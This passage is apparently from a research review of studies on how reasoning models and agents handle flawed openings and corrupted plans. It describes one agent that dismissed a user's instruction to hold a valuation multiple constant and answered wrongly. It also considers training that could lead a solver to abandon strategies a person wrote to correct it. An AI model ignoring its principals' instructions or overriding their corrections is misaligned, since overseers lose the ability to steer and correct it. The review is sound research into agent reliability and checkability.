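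Two remedies have reduced the harm from bad openings. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), models working in parallel read one another's progress. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by bad openings from 19.88 to 7.81 points. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cuts the text off just before the wrong commitment and has the model redo that step. In one geometry problem, the model had wrongly assumed that certain points lay on a circle, and it kept defending the assumption until that text was removed. Both remedies fit the view that a model needs something other than its own earlier text to escape a mistake in that text. Cutting also requires finding the mistake first, which is harder when the mistake is a vague strategy than when it is a specific false claim, such as the one about the circle.

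*AgentPerturb* (2026) studies something closer to a separate plan by altering a plan sketch that an agent carries over from an earlier conversation. In one case, the researchers deleted a company's valuation multiple of 17.1 from the sketch. The figure still appeared twice in the slides the agent could read, and the request included an instruction to hold the multiple constant. The agent dismissed that instruction as irrelevant and gave a wrong answer based on a multiple of 4.5. In another case, the altered sketch pointed to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings, and the agent again gave a wrong answer. These cases show that an agent can follow a plan with a small flaw even when it has access to better information, but they are illustrations and don't establish how often this happens.

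In robot tests in *Alpha* (2026), a language model agent and a scripted controller each succeeded in 33 of 60 runs under ordinary conditions and physical faults. In another 15 runs with corrupted planner output, the agent always failed and the controller always succeeded. However, corrupted output may be unusable, so these runs are weak evidence about what happens when a wrong plan looks sensible.

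A plan can strongly influence an agent's first action without causing it to fail. *The Default Trap* (2026) swapped one priority in a supplied plan, which changed what the agent looked up first. Both versions were workable. In retail and airline tasks, the plan shifted that first choice by 82 to 100 percentage points, while success changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 points compared with no plan, which could be chance. In another setting, the plan had much less influence on Gemini's first choice, but success fell from 100 per cent without a plan to 86.1 per cent with one version and 80.6 per cent with the other. Agents can evidently recover from a different first step, and a plan can do harm that isn't visible in the first step.

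A better test would use an agent trained with strategies and compare four conditions: its own strategy, a plausible wrong one, unrelated text of the same length, and no strategy. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares a model's internal activity with and without a plan in its history, likewise calls for filler text of the same length, shuffled plans, and paraphrases to isolate the effect of a plan's content. The test should also vary how soon the environment contradicts the wrong strategy, to distinguish an agent that recovers after one failed action from one that never recovers.

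A trainer could give the solver some wrong strategies and reward it for reaching the right answer anyway. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes a similar approach, training models to continue from the openings of failed attempts to make them better at recovering from misleading starts. But a solver trained with wrong strategies would learn to abandon any strategy it judged mistaken, including one that a person had written to correct the solver. If the solver had to name the observation that contradicts a strategy before departing from it, a person or a program could check that observation.
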